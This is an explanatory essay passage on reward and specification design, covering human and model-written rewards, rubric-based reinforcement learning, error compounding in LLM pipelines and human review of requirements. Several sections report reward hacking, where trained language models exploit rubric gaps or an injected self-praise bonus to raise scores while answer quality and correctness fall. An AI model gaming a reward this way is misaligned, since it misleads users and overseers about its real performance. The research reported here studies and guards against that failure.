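Knowing which of two rewards works better in one setting thus predicts which works better in another barely better than chance. Some of this disagreement is noise, since each ranking rests on ten training runs per reward. The score also covers all of training, so it penalises rewards that teach the right behaviour slowly. But when Booth and colleagues repeated the extreme cases, they still found the disagreement. In 30 new runs, one human-written reward led to at least 94,790 steps without hunger under one standard algorithm and at most 59,114 under another, according to their statistical bounds.

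They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. In 53% of cases the final reward was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water, so even a perfect learner would not have done what the participant wanted. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A single such result counts as overfitting, so the test is easy to fail.

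Most of the wrong rewards came from participants rating how good each state is and forgetting that the learner adds the numbers up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. These values can make never eating the best policy, even though they look sensible. If the food is nine steps from the water, a trip to the food and back earns about 9 × 0.3 on the way there, 10 × 1 while eating until thirst returns, and 9 × (−1) on the way back. That makes 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while standing at the water and drinking forever earns 0.3 per step.

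A reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have avoided this, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added intermediate rewards.

### Handing the tuning to a language model

Language models now run the same loop. A model reads the task description and some of the simulator's code, writes several reward functions, and revises the most promising one after seeing how policies trained on each behave. In one run, a model wrote eight rewards for a robot that had to press a button. The best led to success in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

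That example comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares six such methods on simulated robots with equal training budgets. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped, and all were simple, such as giving the model a summary of the feedback. Two new methods built from simple choices outperformed the older ones.

Most of these methods pick the winning reward by its benchmark score, so the result can be no closer to anyone's intent than the benchmark is. Two of the study's authors checked this by watching videos of the trained robots. Nine of 67 policies for humanoid robots reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Simple hand-written scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so the fault lay in the benchmark. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch,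 but at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. There were only two raters, and they agreed less about what looks natural than about whether the robot had completed the task, but the force figure doesn't depend on their judgment.

### Comparing a reward with a person's preferences

Designers could also check a reward before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A stakeholder compares pairs of behaviours, and a program works out which behaviour in each pair earns more reward. If the two agree on *P* pairs and disagree on *Q*, and there are no ties, the coefficient is

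(*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*)

The score is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it as long as the behaviours start from the same states.

Their example uses the car from above, with 10 for a safe trip, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. They add a fourth option, a driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, while most people would rather stay parked. The reward matches people's preferences on the other five pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient counts all pairs equally, so it can be fairly high even when whether the car should be on the road depends on the one misranked pair.

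Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps designers. In the first, participants chose between two finished rewards for the food-and-water task. In the second, participants set eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*).

| | Choosing between two rewards (2025) | Setting eight weights (2026) |
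|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11, who each worked with and without the coefficient | 11, of whom 6 had the coefficient |
| Quality without it | Chose the better reward in 65% of cases | 20% of landings on target |
| Quality with it | 93–95% | 63% |
| Mental workload | Fell from 3.2 to 1.8–2.0 on a scale of 1 to 7 | 30% lower |
| Effort | 50–60% of the time, not a significant difference | 44 adjustments instead of 50 |

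The gain in quality is large in both studies, but the second study has little evidence for it. Its comparison group had five people, and the published average and standard error are possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. The saving in effort is less convincing. Participants in the second study still made 44 adjustments, and the times in the first leave out the work of ranking the behaviours. The researchers also computed that ranking from the task's true score instead of getting it from a human expert.

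Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had a program choose the eight weights to match one person's 148 comparisons as closely as possible. Policies trained on the resulting reward landed on target 70% of the time, compared with 100% for policies trained on the simulator's built-in reward, so fitting the comparisons still did not fully capture the task.

### What "aligned" means when a model writes the reward

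Claims that a model-written reward is aligned depend on what the researchers compared it with. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) covers instructions about the order of subtasks, such as having a household robot alternate between carrying apples and carrying eggs to the sink. Whether the robot follows this instruction depends on its earlier moves, as with the rule that a car should refuel exactly once, but an ordinary reward considers only the current state and action. Qian and colleagues therefore ask GPT-4o for two rewards, one for choosing the next subtask given the previous one and one for carrying it out.

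They measured alignment in two ways. First, they scored the policies against rewards they had written by hand for the same instructions. Among policies that completed the rescue task, 69% of those with two-level rewards got the highest possible score, compared with 13% of those with ordinary rewards. The corresponding shares were 63% and 0% in the household task, and 93% and 10% in a kitchen task. Each group had only about ten policies. Second, 30 people online watched videos and rated how well the behaviour fitted the instruction. Two-level rewards averaged 4.6 out of 5 in the rescue task and 4.5 in the kitchen task, compared with 3.5 and 1.7 for ordinary ones.

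Both measures test only whether the reward matches the instruction. They can expose a mistranslation. For example, the robot was supposed to avoid a stool on its way to pick up or deliver an egg, but the ordinary rewards penalised closeness to the stool only at the moment of picking up or putting down. Neither measure can show whether the writer left something out of the instruction.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, rely less on a model to write a whole reward. In their system, EARS, two language models first discuss what matters and write code for a few measurements, such as the number of critically ill people and the strictness of a lockdown. The system generates pairs of outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown versus more under looser rules. A model given the stakeholder's description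 picks the better outcome in each pair, and a program fits the measurements' weights to those choices.

Here "aligned" means a high Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between the new reward and a known one, over 500 simulated trajectories. For an insulin-dosing task that put health first, code written directly from a realistic description scored 0.27 and EARS scored 0.85. The direct method scored 0.21 when given a much more detailed description, which a model had derived from the code of the true reward. It did well on a motorway task where only average speed counted, scoring 0.94 with the realistic description and 1.00 with the detailed one. When safe distances mattered too, it scored 0.27 and 0.17, and EARS did no better than 0.20. Models seem to convert a single aim into code easily but have trouble judging how much of one aim to give up for another.

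These are averages of three runs, and no human has yet labelled the invented pairs. The measure may also miss behaviour that a learner would discover by training on the new reward, because its 500 trajectories come from a learner that trained on the true reward.

### Two ways a rubric fails

In rubric-based training, a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the desirable criteria the answer meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the weight of all the criteria. Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain has three criteria: naming the likely causes (weight 5), telling the patient when to call an ambulance (weight 4) and mentioning follow-up care (weight 1). A short, correct answer that omits only follow-up care scores 0.9, while one that covers all three points but also recommends a dangerous dose of aspirin scores 1.0,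 because no criterion covers dosage.

The judge has made no mistake here, because no criterion concerns the dose. It would have made one if it had given credit for follow-up care that the answer never mentioned. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate rubric omissions from judge errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. Three leading models then scored the answers on the same rubrics, and the researchers counted a judge error wherever all three rejected a point that the training judge had credited. To find what the rubrics omit, they had leading models compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric, rating quality from 1 to 7.

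| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Newly credited points that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| The same, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| Change in overall quality without the rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| The same, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were nearly the same. Both judges gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, read claims into answers that never made them, and accepted material that was merely on the same topic.

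A better judge removes most of these errors and reduces the loss of quality, but some loss remains because even a perfect judge answers only the questions in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%, rating the trained model's answers as more complete (+1.07) but less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less factually correct (−0.85).

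Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Rubrics that doctors wrote for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, are less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer can be wrong. This explanation fits the training results, in which answers became longer and contained more false claims, but Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested whether rebalancing the weights would prevent this.

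All the evaluators in this experiment are language models, and each setting had only one training run. The judges without a rubric may also favor brevity more than a worried patient would, though the fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss.

One remedy is to add criteria for what an answer must not do. In the chest-pain example, a criterion for dangerous doses with a weight of −5 would lower the second answer to 10/15, or 0.67, and raise the first to 14/15, or 0.93. But this helps only with faults that someone has thought of. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also suggest updating rubrics as new faults appear during training, but they leave this to future work.

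They tested a way to decide when to stop training. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how probable those answers are without the rubric. The closer this is to their probability with the rubric, the more the model has absorbed the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The measure needs no outside judge, but it only tracks how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect problems the rubric omits.

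### How training enlarges a small omission

The same gap in a specification does more harm in a reward than in a monitor. Suppose a specification for the autopilot requires enough airspeed but doesn't mention altitude. A monitor will miss the occasional flight in which the autopilot dives to gain speed. A learner rewarded for airspeed tries many manoeuvres and repeats the ones that earn the most reward, so it will dive every time if diving is the quickest way to gain speed.

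Training can greatly amplify a small error in the reward. Language model training often includes a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for drifting from the original model. If a feature of an answer earns an undeserved bonus *b* and doesn't otherwise affect the reward, the optimal result of this training multiplies the odds of that feature by *e*<sup>*b*/β</sup>. For a feature that occurs in 1% of answers and earns an extra 0.1, training raises its share to 60% with β = 0.02 and to more than 99% with β = 0.01. If nobody trains on the judge's scores, the share stays at 1%.

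Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) produced the effect deliberately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the training score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Normal training raised that score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The bonus is large, given that Wang and colleagues count any unaltered score above 0.5 as a success. A subtler fault might do less damage or take longer to show.

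The learner has to find a fault by chance before it can exploit it. This took between 68 and 478 steps, and in two settings it never happened, perhaps because the feature was too rare in answers to those questions. A fault can therefore go unnoticed in designers' short trial runs and appear when they train the final system for longer.

Testing a reward on existing data has the same weakness. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a bad policy, mainly because training moves the system towards behaviour that is rare in those data. A monitor avoids this problem only while nobody optimises against it. Engineers who keep adjusting a system until the alarms stop are also searching for behaviour that passes, though more slowly than training does.

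## How errors combine over several steps

Most of the error rates so far describe a single step. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If step *i* is faithful with probability *p*ᵢ and errors at different steps are independent, a chain of *n* steps is faithful with probability

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If each of four independent steps translates a requirement correctly with probability 0.9, the probability that all four do is about 0.66. About a third of the requirements can therefore go wrong even though each step looks fairly reliable. For the whole chain to reach 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.974.

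### From robot scenarios to verification queries

Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, tested a chain of three steps with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It starts from a description of robots working with people, for example to deliver coffee. The model extracts separate requirements, discards those that the formal model of the scenario can't express, and translates the rest into queries for a verification tool. These were the results:

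- 81.8% of the extracted requirements matched an entry on the researchers' own list at least partly.
- The filter kept 94.2% of the requirements that the tool could verify.
- 77.8% of the translations were correct.

The product is about 0.60. Tagliaferro and colleagues do not calculate it, and it is not a measured success rate. They tested each step separately on correct input, so that mistakes in earlier steps could not affect the result. Their abstract gives 77.8% as the accuracy of the pipeline, but that is the accuracy of the last step alone.

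The three percentages are also calculated from different sets: the 55 requirements the model extracted, the 52 verifiable entries on the researchers' list, and 72 queries. A stakeholder would rather know how many of the original requirements survive. Of the 71 on the list, 43 had at least a partial counterpart among the extracted ones. Using that share as the first factor lowers the product to 0.44. Counting only exact matches among the extracted requirements lowers it to 0.32.

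Difficult material can cause errors at several steps. In the scenario where a user guides a transport robot, the model missed 15 of 26 requirements and also had its lowest translation score, 57%. Suppose half of all requirements never go wrong, while the other half have a 0.8 probability of staying correct at each of four steps. Each step then scores 0.9 on average. Multiplying those averages gives 66%, but the whole chain is right in (1 + 0.8⁴)/2, or about 70%, of cases.

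### How one step affects another

An early error can make later ones more likely. If the extraction step turns "wait until the person has taken the cup" into "wait near the person", the translator has to invent a distance and a duration. Suppose the first step is right in 90% of cases, and the second is right in 95% of cases after a correct first step but only 50% after a faulty one. Both steps are right in 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of cases, and changing the 50% figure would not affect this. But 5% of the results now contain two errors, compared with 0.5% if the steps were independent. Testing each step on correct input can therefore show how many results are free of errors, but not how many errors the other results contain.

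Language models show a similar effect within one long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier mistakes, and that asking them to check their work doesn't fully prevent this. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason before answering. Hiding old turns from the model also helped, but a translator can't do without the document it has to translate.

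A later step may also repair an earlier error by accident. For example, if a translator drops "while flying" from the airspeed requirement but the application starts the monitor only after take-off, a parked aeroplane causes no alarm until someone reuses the monitor in another application. If each step is right in 90% of cases and the second repairs a third of the first one's errors, the result is right in about 84% of cases, compared with 81% without repairs.

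People are more likely to repair errors when they have sources other than the document. In a survey at a large German company, Mund and colleagues found that meetings conveyed requirements in 29 of 31 projects, personal conversations in 27, and written specifications in only 23. An automated chain loses these extra sources unless someone adds them. Even with them, repairs aren't dependable, as shown by the briefed students who still tested for the wrong behaviour.

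Attempts to repair errors can introduce new ones. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) tested three models on correcting 578 faulty specifications, with instructions and examples for each type of error. Some formatting errors disappeared, but errors in which data a specification covers became considerably more common. The models could often detect that a specification was wrong but had trouble identifying the error.

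Two steps can also share a misreading, so their results agree. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write programs, kept the faulty ones, and asked the models for tests that would expose the faults. Tests written before the code detected 25% of the faults, and tests written after the faulty code about 14%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no apparent difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. But writing the tests first doesn't make them fully independent of the code, because a model can misread a description the same way twice even without seeing its own code, much as repeated samples share errors.

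Finally, nobody can recover a lost condition from the output alone. Once "while flying" is gone, the formula is the same as if the requirement had never contained those words. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can be lost when a small model repeatedly translates a news item into Thai and back. The original said that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, a bus had been fined $50,000. After a hundred, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation, and nothing in the text indicated that the original involved a lorry.

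A model can use general knowledge to guess what is missing, but it may guess wrong. In the robot scenarios, Gemini left out conditions that prevent endless loops and added others that the text didn't contain, such as a safe following distance.

### A longer chain, measured from end to end

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how errors build up when a model edits the same document repeatedly. In each round trip, the model makes a change, such as splitting a set of accounts by type of expense, and then reverses it. A perfect model would restore the original. The table gives the average similarity to the original, where 100 means no loss. The last column shows what the score would be if every round trip preserved the same share as the first.

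| Model | After one round trip | After ten | Predicted by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |

Multiplication predicts lower scores than all four models actually got. This may be partly because the edits repeat and a model can't lose the same content twice. The scores also measure similarity, so they don't directly test the formula for probabilities. Still, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip and 16 points apart after ten, so a one-step test can be a poor predictor of results over a long chain.

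Average scores fall gradually, but individual documents' scores rarely do. About 80% of the total loss comes from round trips that lower a document's score by at least 10 points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 38% of runs had at least one such drop. A reviewer who checks a few documents may therefore see only nearly intact ones.

### Later signs of an earlier error

Some errors come to light only when a later step puts the specification to use. What people notice depends on the kind of error.

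| Later sign | Earlier error it can reveal | Related error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two requirements contradict each other | A wrong limit in one of them | The same wrong limit in both |
| A program fails a test | The programmer and tester read the requirement differently | Both misread it in the same way |
| A monitor raises a false alarm | A missing exception or a limit that is too tight | A limit that is too loose |
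| A trained system behaves oddly | A gap in the reward that training exploits | A penalty on useful behaviour, which then never appears |

Moitra, Siu and colleagues, in *Towards Development of Complete and Conflict-Free Requirements*, give an example of a contradiction detected by ASSERT, a tool that General Electric uses for aircraft software. A pressure sensor has two channels, and the system should report a fault if their readings differ by more than 15. An engineer writes one requirement to report a fault at a difference of 15 or more when the sensor's status is good, and another to report no fault at 15 or less. ASSERT finds that the two conflict at exactly 15, so the engineer changes "15 or more" to "more than 15". ASSERT then reports that no requirement covers a difference above 15 when the status is bad.

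Changing the other requirement to "less than 15" would also have removed the conflict, so the engineer still had to know which fix matched the intent. If both requirements had used 51 instead of 15, the tool would have reported the same conflict at exactly 51, and resolving it would have left the wrong limit in place.

Checks that rest on different assumptions can reveal more errors. Wang and colleagues repeated an earlier study's verification work, done with NASA's tool CoCoSim, but used the rounded arithmetic of real computers instead of exact fractions. This exposed an error that the earlier check had missed. They also found a human error in the earlier study.

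### Why permissive errors stay silent

A specification that is too strict causes trouble even when the system works properly. One that is too permissive matters only when the system misbehaves in a way the specification doesn't forbid, and even then it triggers no alarm.

Suppose one monitor wrongly forbids a harmless manoeuvre that occurs on one flight in 100. In 1,000 flights it raises about ten false alarms, and somebody will complain. Another monitor overlooks a dangerous fault that occurs on one flight in 100,000. There is a 99% chance that this fault never occurs in 1,000 flights, so the second monitor will probably have the better record despite missing a dangerous fault.

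Complaints therefore change the mix of errors over time. If a new set of specifications has ten errors of each kind, and engineers correct eight of the strict ones but only one of the permissive ones, nine of the eleven that remain are permissive. A hasty correction can also turn a strict error into a permissive one. For example, an engineer might stop alarms from parked aeroplanes by switching the monitor off below 1,000 feet, but this also removes the alarm during take-off and landing, when a pilot has the least height in which to recover from a stall.

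Training can reverse this pattern. Optimization enlarges gaps in a reward, so a permissive error may become obvious, while a strict one can go unnoticed. For example, an autopilot that loses reward for every steep turn will stop making them, and the error may not show until the aircraft needs one to avoid a collision.

Errors by better models may also be harder to spot. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models mostly deleted content while leading models mostly altered it, and a wrong number is usually harder to notice than a missing page.

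### Whether late correction costs far more

Engineers often justify early review by the cost of fixing errors late. Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that errors become much more expensive to fix the longer they remain, and he developed the claim in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The usual explanation is that changing one sentence in a requirement can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and the manual.

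In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that a fix after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than one during requirements and design. They put the ratio closer to 5 for small, noncritical systems, and noted that good architecture lowers it even for large ones. *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001) repeats an estimate that requirements errors cost 50 to 200 times as much to fix once they reach users.

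The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of the claim to the 1981 book or related work by Boehm. They mention reports of ratios above 100 from Toshiba and IBM, but also NASA data in which certain noncritical errors took 1.2 hours to fix early and 1.5 hours late. Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, report that a literature search found only ten papers that had tested the claim, five of which supported it. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) still cites the high cost of early defects as a reason requirements matter.

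Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their working time to the minute. They found no consistent or substantial increase in the time needed to fix an error later. These are the times for errors that arose in the requirements phase:

| Where developers removed the error | Median time | Time that 90% of fixes did not exceed |
|---|---|---|
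| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Design inspection | 9 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Code inspection | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Test of a single unit | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Integration test | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| System test | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

The differences were not statistically significant, but fix times varied so much that the study could easily have missed a doubling or tripling. The medians for the last two tests are about 2 and 2.5 times the median for the first. In the 1981 figures, a requirements error found in testing costs 50 times the original cost, and an increase of that size would have been obvious.

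The projects were mostly small, with a median of six people and 61 days. All used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews, which was developed by the employer of two of the researchers. About a quarter of the defects concerned documentation. The researchers divided the time for each review or test session equally among the defects it uncovered, which can hide one very time-consuming error among several quick ones. Most importantly, the data stop at delivery. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may persist in very large systems, and that modern tools and methods may have reduced it elsewhere.

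Retraining a model only partly resembles these projects. Editing a reward may take ten minutes, like a typical fix in the study, but somebody then has to retrain the system and repeat the evaluations. If that takes two weeks, an error found just after training takes two weeks longer to fix than one found just before it. The time needed to fix an error jumps at that point instead of growing steadily from phase to phase, though the jump is smaller if a short period of extra training is enough.

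Replacing a monitor on a company's own server is probably similar to the fixes in the study. In a fleet of aeroplanes, the new monitor may need further tests, a regulator's approval and installation in every aircraft. This work happens after delivery, so the data from the 171 projects doesn't cover it. The fix times also leave out any damage an error does before someone finds it. For a monitor that misses stalls, that damage could far outweigh the work of correcting the formula.

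## How many errors people find when they review each kind of document

Quick fixes help only if somebody finds the error, which often means a person has to read the document. Two measures describe how well reviewers find errors. The share found is the number of real errors a reviewer reports divided by the number in the document. The review yield is the number of real errors found per hour of human review.

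The reviewer who finds errors fastest may not find the largest share of them. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, had 30 students search requirements documents for errors. One student found 9 of 30 errors (30%) in 88 minutes, or 6.1 per hour, the highest rate of any student. Another, working on a different document, found 13 of 29 (45%), the highest share, but took 195 minutes, or 4.0 per hour. The researchers removed false reports from the results, so neither measure includes the time a real project would spend sorting them out.

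### How researchers know the number of errors

Researchers can calculate yield from the number of errors found and the time spent, but to calculate the share of errors found, they need to know how many the document contains. Most experiments get this total by seeding, which means planting errors in the document beforehand, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

Researchers can also estimate the total from the overlap between two reviewers. Suppose A finds 12 errors and B finds 5, of which A also found 3. A has then found 60% of B's errors. If A is equally good at finding all the others, A's 12 errors are 60% of the total, which is therefore

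12 × 5 / 3 = 20

Together they have found 14 errors, so about six remain.

These numbers come from *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which checked 300 model-written specifications in Lean. A was a human expert. B was a series of attempts to prove that two versions of each specification's postcondition were equivalent. A computer can run one of the two versions on test cases. The estimate of 20 is not from the paper and is probably too high, because such a proof can't expose an error that both versions share. One error that only the proof attempts caught was a missing pair of brackets, which made the formula reject every output, although the formula looked right to the expert.

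With two human reviewers, the estimate is more likely to be too low, because both tend to find the easy errors. In the experiment by Regnell and colleagues, 15 students read the same document about a parking garage and found 23% of its 30 errors on average. Together they missed six errors, whereas 15 such readers would have missed about half an error if all the errors had been equally easy to find.

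### Checklists and perspectives for written requirements

Many reviewers work with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether each name is unique. *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) describes several weaknesses of checklists. A checklist usually reflects past errors, so reviewers can miss new kinds. It often doesn't explain how to answer its questions, and it leaves no record of the reviewer's reasoning. It also makes every reviewer check everything.

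In perspective-based reading, each reviewer instead reads as someone who will use the document, and produces something from it. The user drafts a manual, the designer sketches a design and the tester writes tests. For every requirement, the tester asks questions such as whether there is enough information to build a test and whether a programmer could interpret the sentence differently. A tester reading the airspeed requirement has to decide whether touching 100 m/s for an instant counts as a pass, and so notices the ambiguity.

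*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues) tested the method on professional software developers at NASA, 12 in a 1994 pilot and 14 in the main run in 1995. The developers first reviewed two documents with their usual method. Two days later, they learned one of the three perspectives and reviewed two more. The general documents, about a cash machine and a parking garage, had 29 and 27 planted errors. Two documents about NASA flight software had 15 each. The researchers also simulated teams by combining the error lists of three reviewers who had worked alone. The table gives the average share of errors found in 1995.

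| Documents | Reviewers | Usual method | Perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | One person | 25% | 32% |
| General | Simulated team of three | 48% | 62% |
| NASA flight software | One person | 47% | 51% |
| NASA flight software | Simulated team of three | 79% | 85% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for individuals on the NASA documents. None of the differences in the pilot were significant at the usual 5% level.

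Little of the gain on the general documents seems to come from different perspectives finding different errors, which is the theory behind the method. Three reviewers who each find 25% of the errors independently would together find about 57%, and at 32% each they would find about 69%, so most of the teams' improvement could come from each person finding more. Practice may also have helped, since everyone used the perspectives second, and there was no control group to measure its effect. Reviewers with more years of experience in their assigned role did no better, and some experienced reviewers went back to their usual method.

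Regnell and colleagues tested the theory directly. They gave each of their 30 students one perspective and one of the two general documents. On average, the students found 25% of the errors, at about 2.7 per hour. Students reading as users, designers and testers did not differ significantly in the share of errors they found, the number they found per hour, or which errors they found. Of the 24 errors found in each document, 10 were found by at least one student from each perspective.

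This is evidence against the theory, but not strong evidence. Only five students read each document from each perspective, while the researchers assumed ten in the simulation they used to show that their test was sensitive enough. The table of who found which error lists none for the student who found 13, and the test for the cash-machine document used that table. The experiment also had no group that reviewed the documents without a perspective, so it can't show whether the method helps reviewers in some other way.

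Regnell and colleagues also summarise nine earlier experiments on this and a related method. Three compared the use of perspectives with reviewers' usual or unguided reading, and in all three, perspectives raised the share of errors found on at least some documents. In one of the three, with 66 students, perspectives also lowered productivity, so reviewers spent more effort on each error they found.

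Berling and Runeson (2003) report in *Evaluation of a Perspective Based Review Method Applied in an Industrial Setting* that engineers on an industrial project found more faults per hour when they reviewed requirements from a tester's perspective than when they had earlier used a checklist. The rate rose from 1.2 to 1.9 faults per hour, and the number of faults found per page rose from 0.5 to 2.4. These figures imply that the engineers spent about 76 minutes on each page instead of 25, which explains much of the increase per page. The increase per hour is more impressive, because errors get harder to find as a reader spends longer on a page. But the later documents may have contained more errors, and Berling and Runeson say they can't judge what caused the difference.

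### Inspections of design models

Laitenberger and colleagues compared the same two methods on designs in UML, a standard set of diagrams that show a program's parts and how they interact. The 18 participants were practitioners on a training course, and none had taken part in an inspection before. They reviewed designs for an online quiz, with 21 planted errors, and a shop's sales system, with 19. Each person used a checklist on one design and a perspective on the other. The order varied between groups, so practice is less likely to explain the results than in the NASA experiment. Participants read alone and then met in teams of three.

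| | Checklist | Perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Share found by a team | 43% | 58% |
| Reading time per error | 85 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Meeting time per error | 47 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Total time per error | 132 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Yield per person-hour | 0.45 | 1.07 |

The times are totals for all three people. Judging by these times, checklist users also read for about 50% longer, probably because each of them had to check everything. The meetings uncovered very few new errors, and the researchers left those out of the count. Meetings are meant for agreeing on a list of errors and removing false reports, but with the checklist they took more than a third of the total time.

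The gap between the methods is large for an experiment with only six teams. A weak checklist may explain part of it, since the researchers found no existing one for such models and wrote their own.

### Judging specifications in temporal logic

Reviewers of temporal logic have trouble even when they need only approve or reject a specification. The robot-game experiment in *STL*, by Siu, Leahy and Mann, used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that handles numerical measurements and time limits. The 62 participants saw a map and a specification that limited the routes a blue robot could take. To win, the robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. In each of 30 cases, participants decided whether every allowed route would win, some allowed route could lose, or no route could satisfy the specification.

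On average, reviewers were right 45% of the time. Guessing randomly among the three answers would score 33%, but approving every specification without reading it would score about 50%, because half of them were valid.

Participants were right more than half the time about valid specifications, but less than half the time about those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning route and stop when they find it. One winning route shows only that the sets *S* and *I* overlap, whereas approval requires every route in *S* to be in *I*. Suppose a specification tells the robot to fetch the flag and return within 30 steps but doesn't mention the red robots. A reader will easily imagine a sensible route that avoids them, but the specification also allows a route straight into a red robot.

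Participants who saw the formulas as indented English text or decision trees were not significantly more accurate than those who saw raw formulas. People preferred the English version, so their preference was a poor guide to accuracy. However, the English text only replaced symbols with words, and a better explanation might help more.

The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Participants more familiar with the subject scored somewhat higher, but a project couldn't use these experts' confidence to decide which of their approvals to recheck.

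A 2024 follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, also called *STL*, gave 55 people only two possible answers, valid or invalid. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the three groups had to draw example routes before answering. They scored 66% and 67%, not significantly better than the 62% scored by the group that drew none. The groups that drew routes had to draw three winning ones to approve a specification, so they could approve it without looking for a losing one.

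Most participants in both experiments were members of the public who had just learned the game, and nobody lost money for approving a dangerous specification. An engineer who knows the system may do better, but Siu and colleagues found a similar tendency to approve when they reanalysed answers that Greenman and colleagues had collected from students and researchers who knew LTL.

### Why a bias towards approval is so harmful

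Wrongly rejecting a specification wastes time, because somebody looks at it again and finds nothing wrong. People have less reason to look again at a specification that was wrongly approved, and if it is too permissive, later steps are unlikely to reveal the error either.

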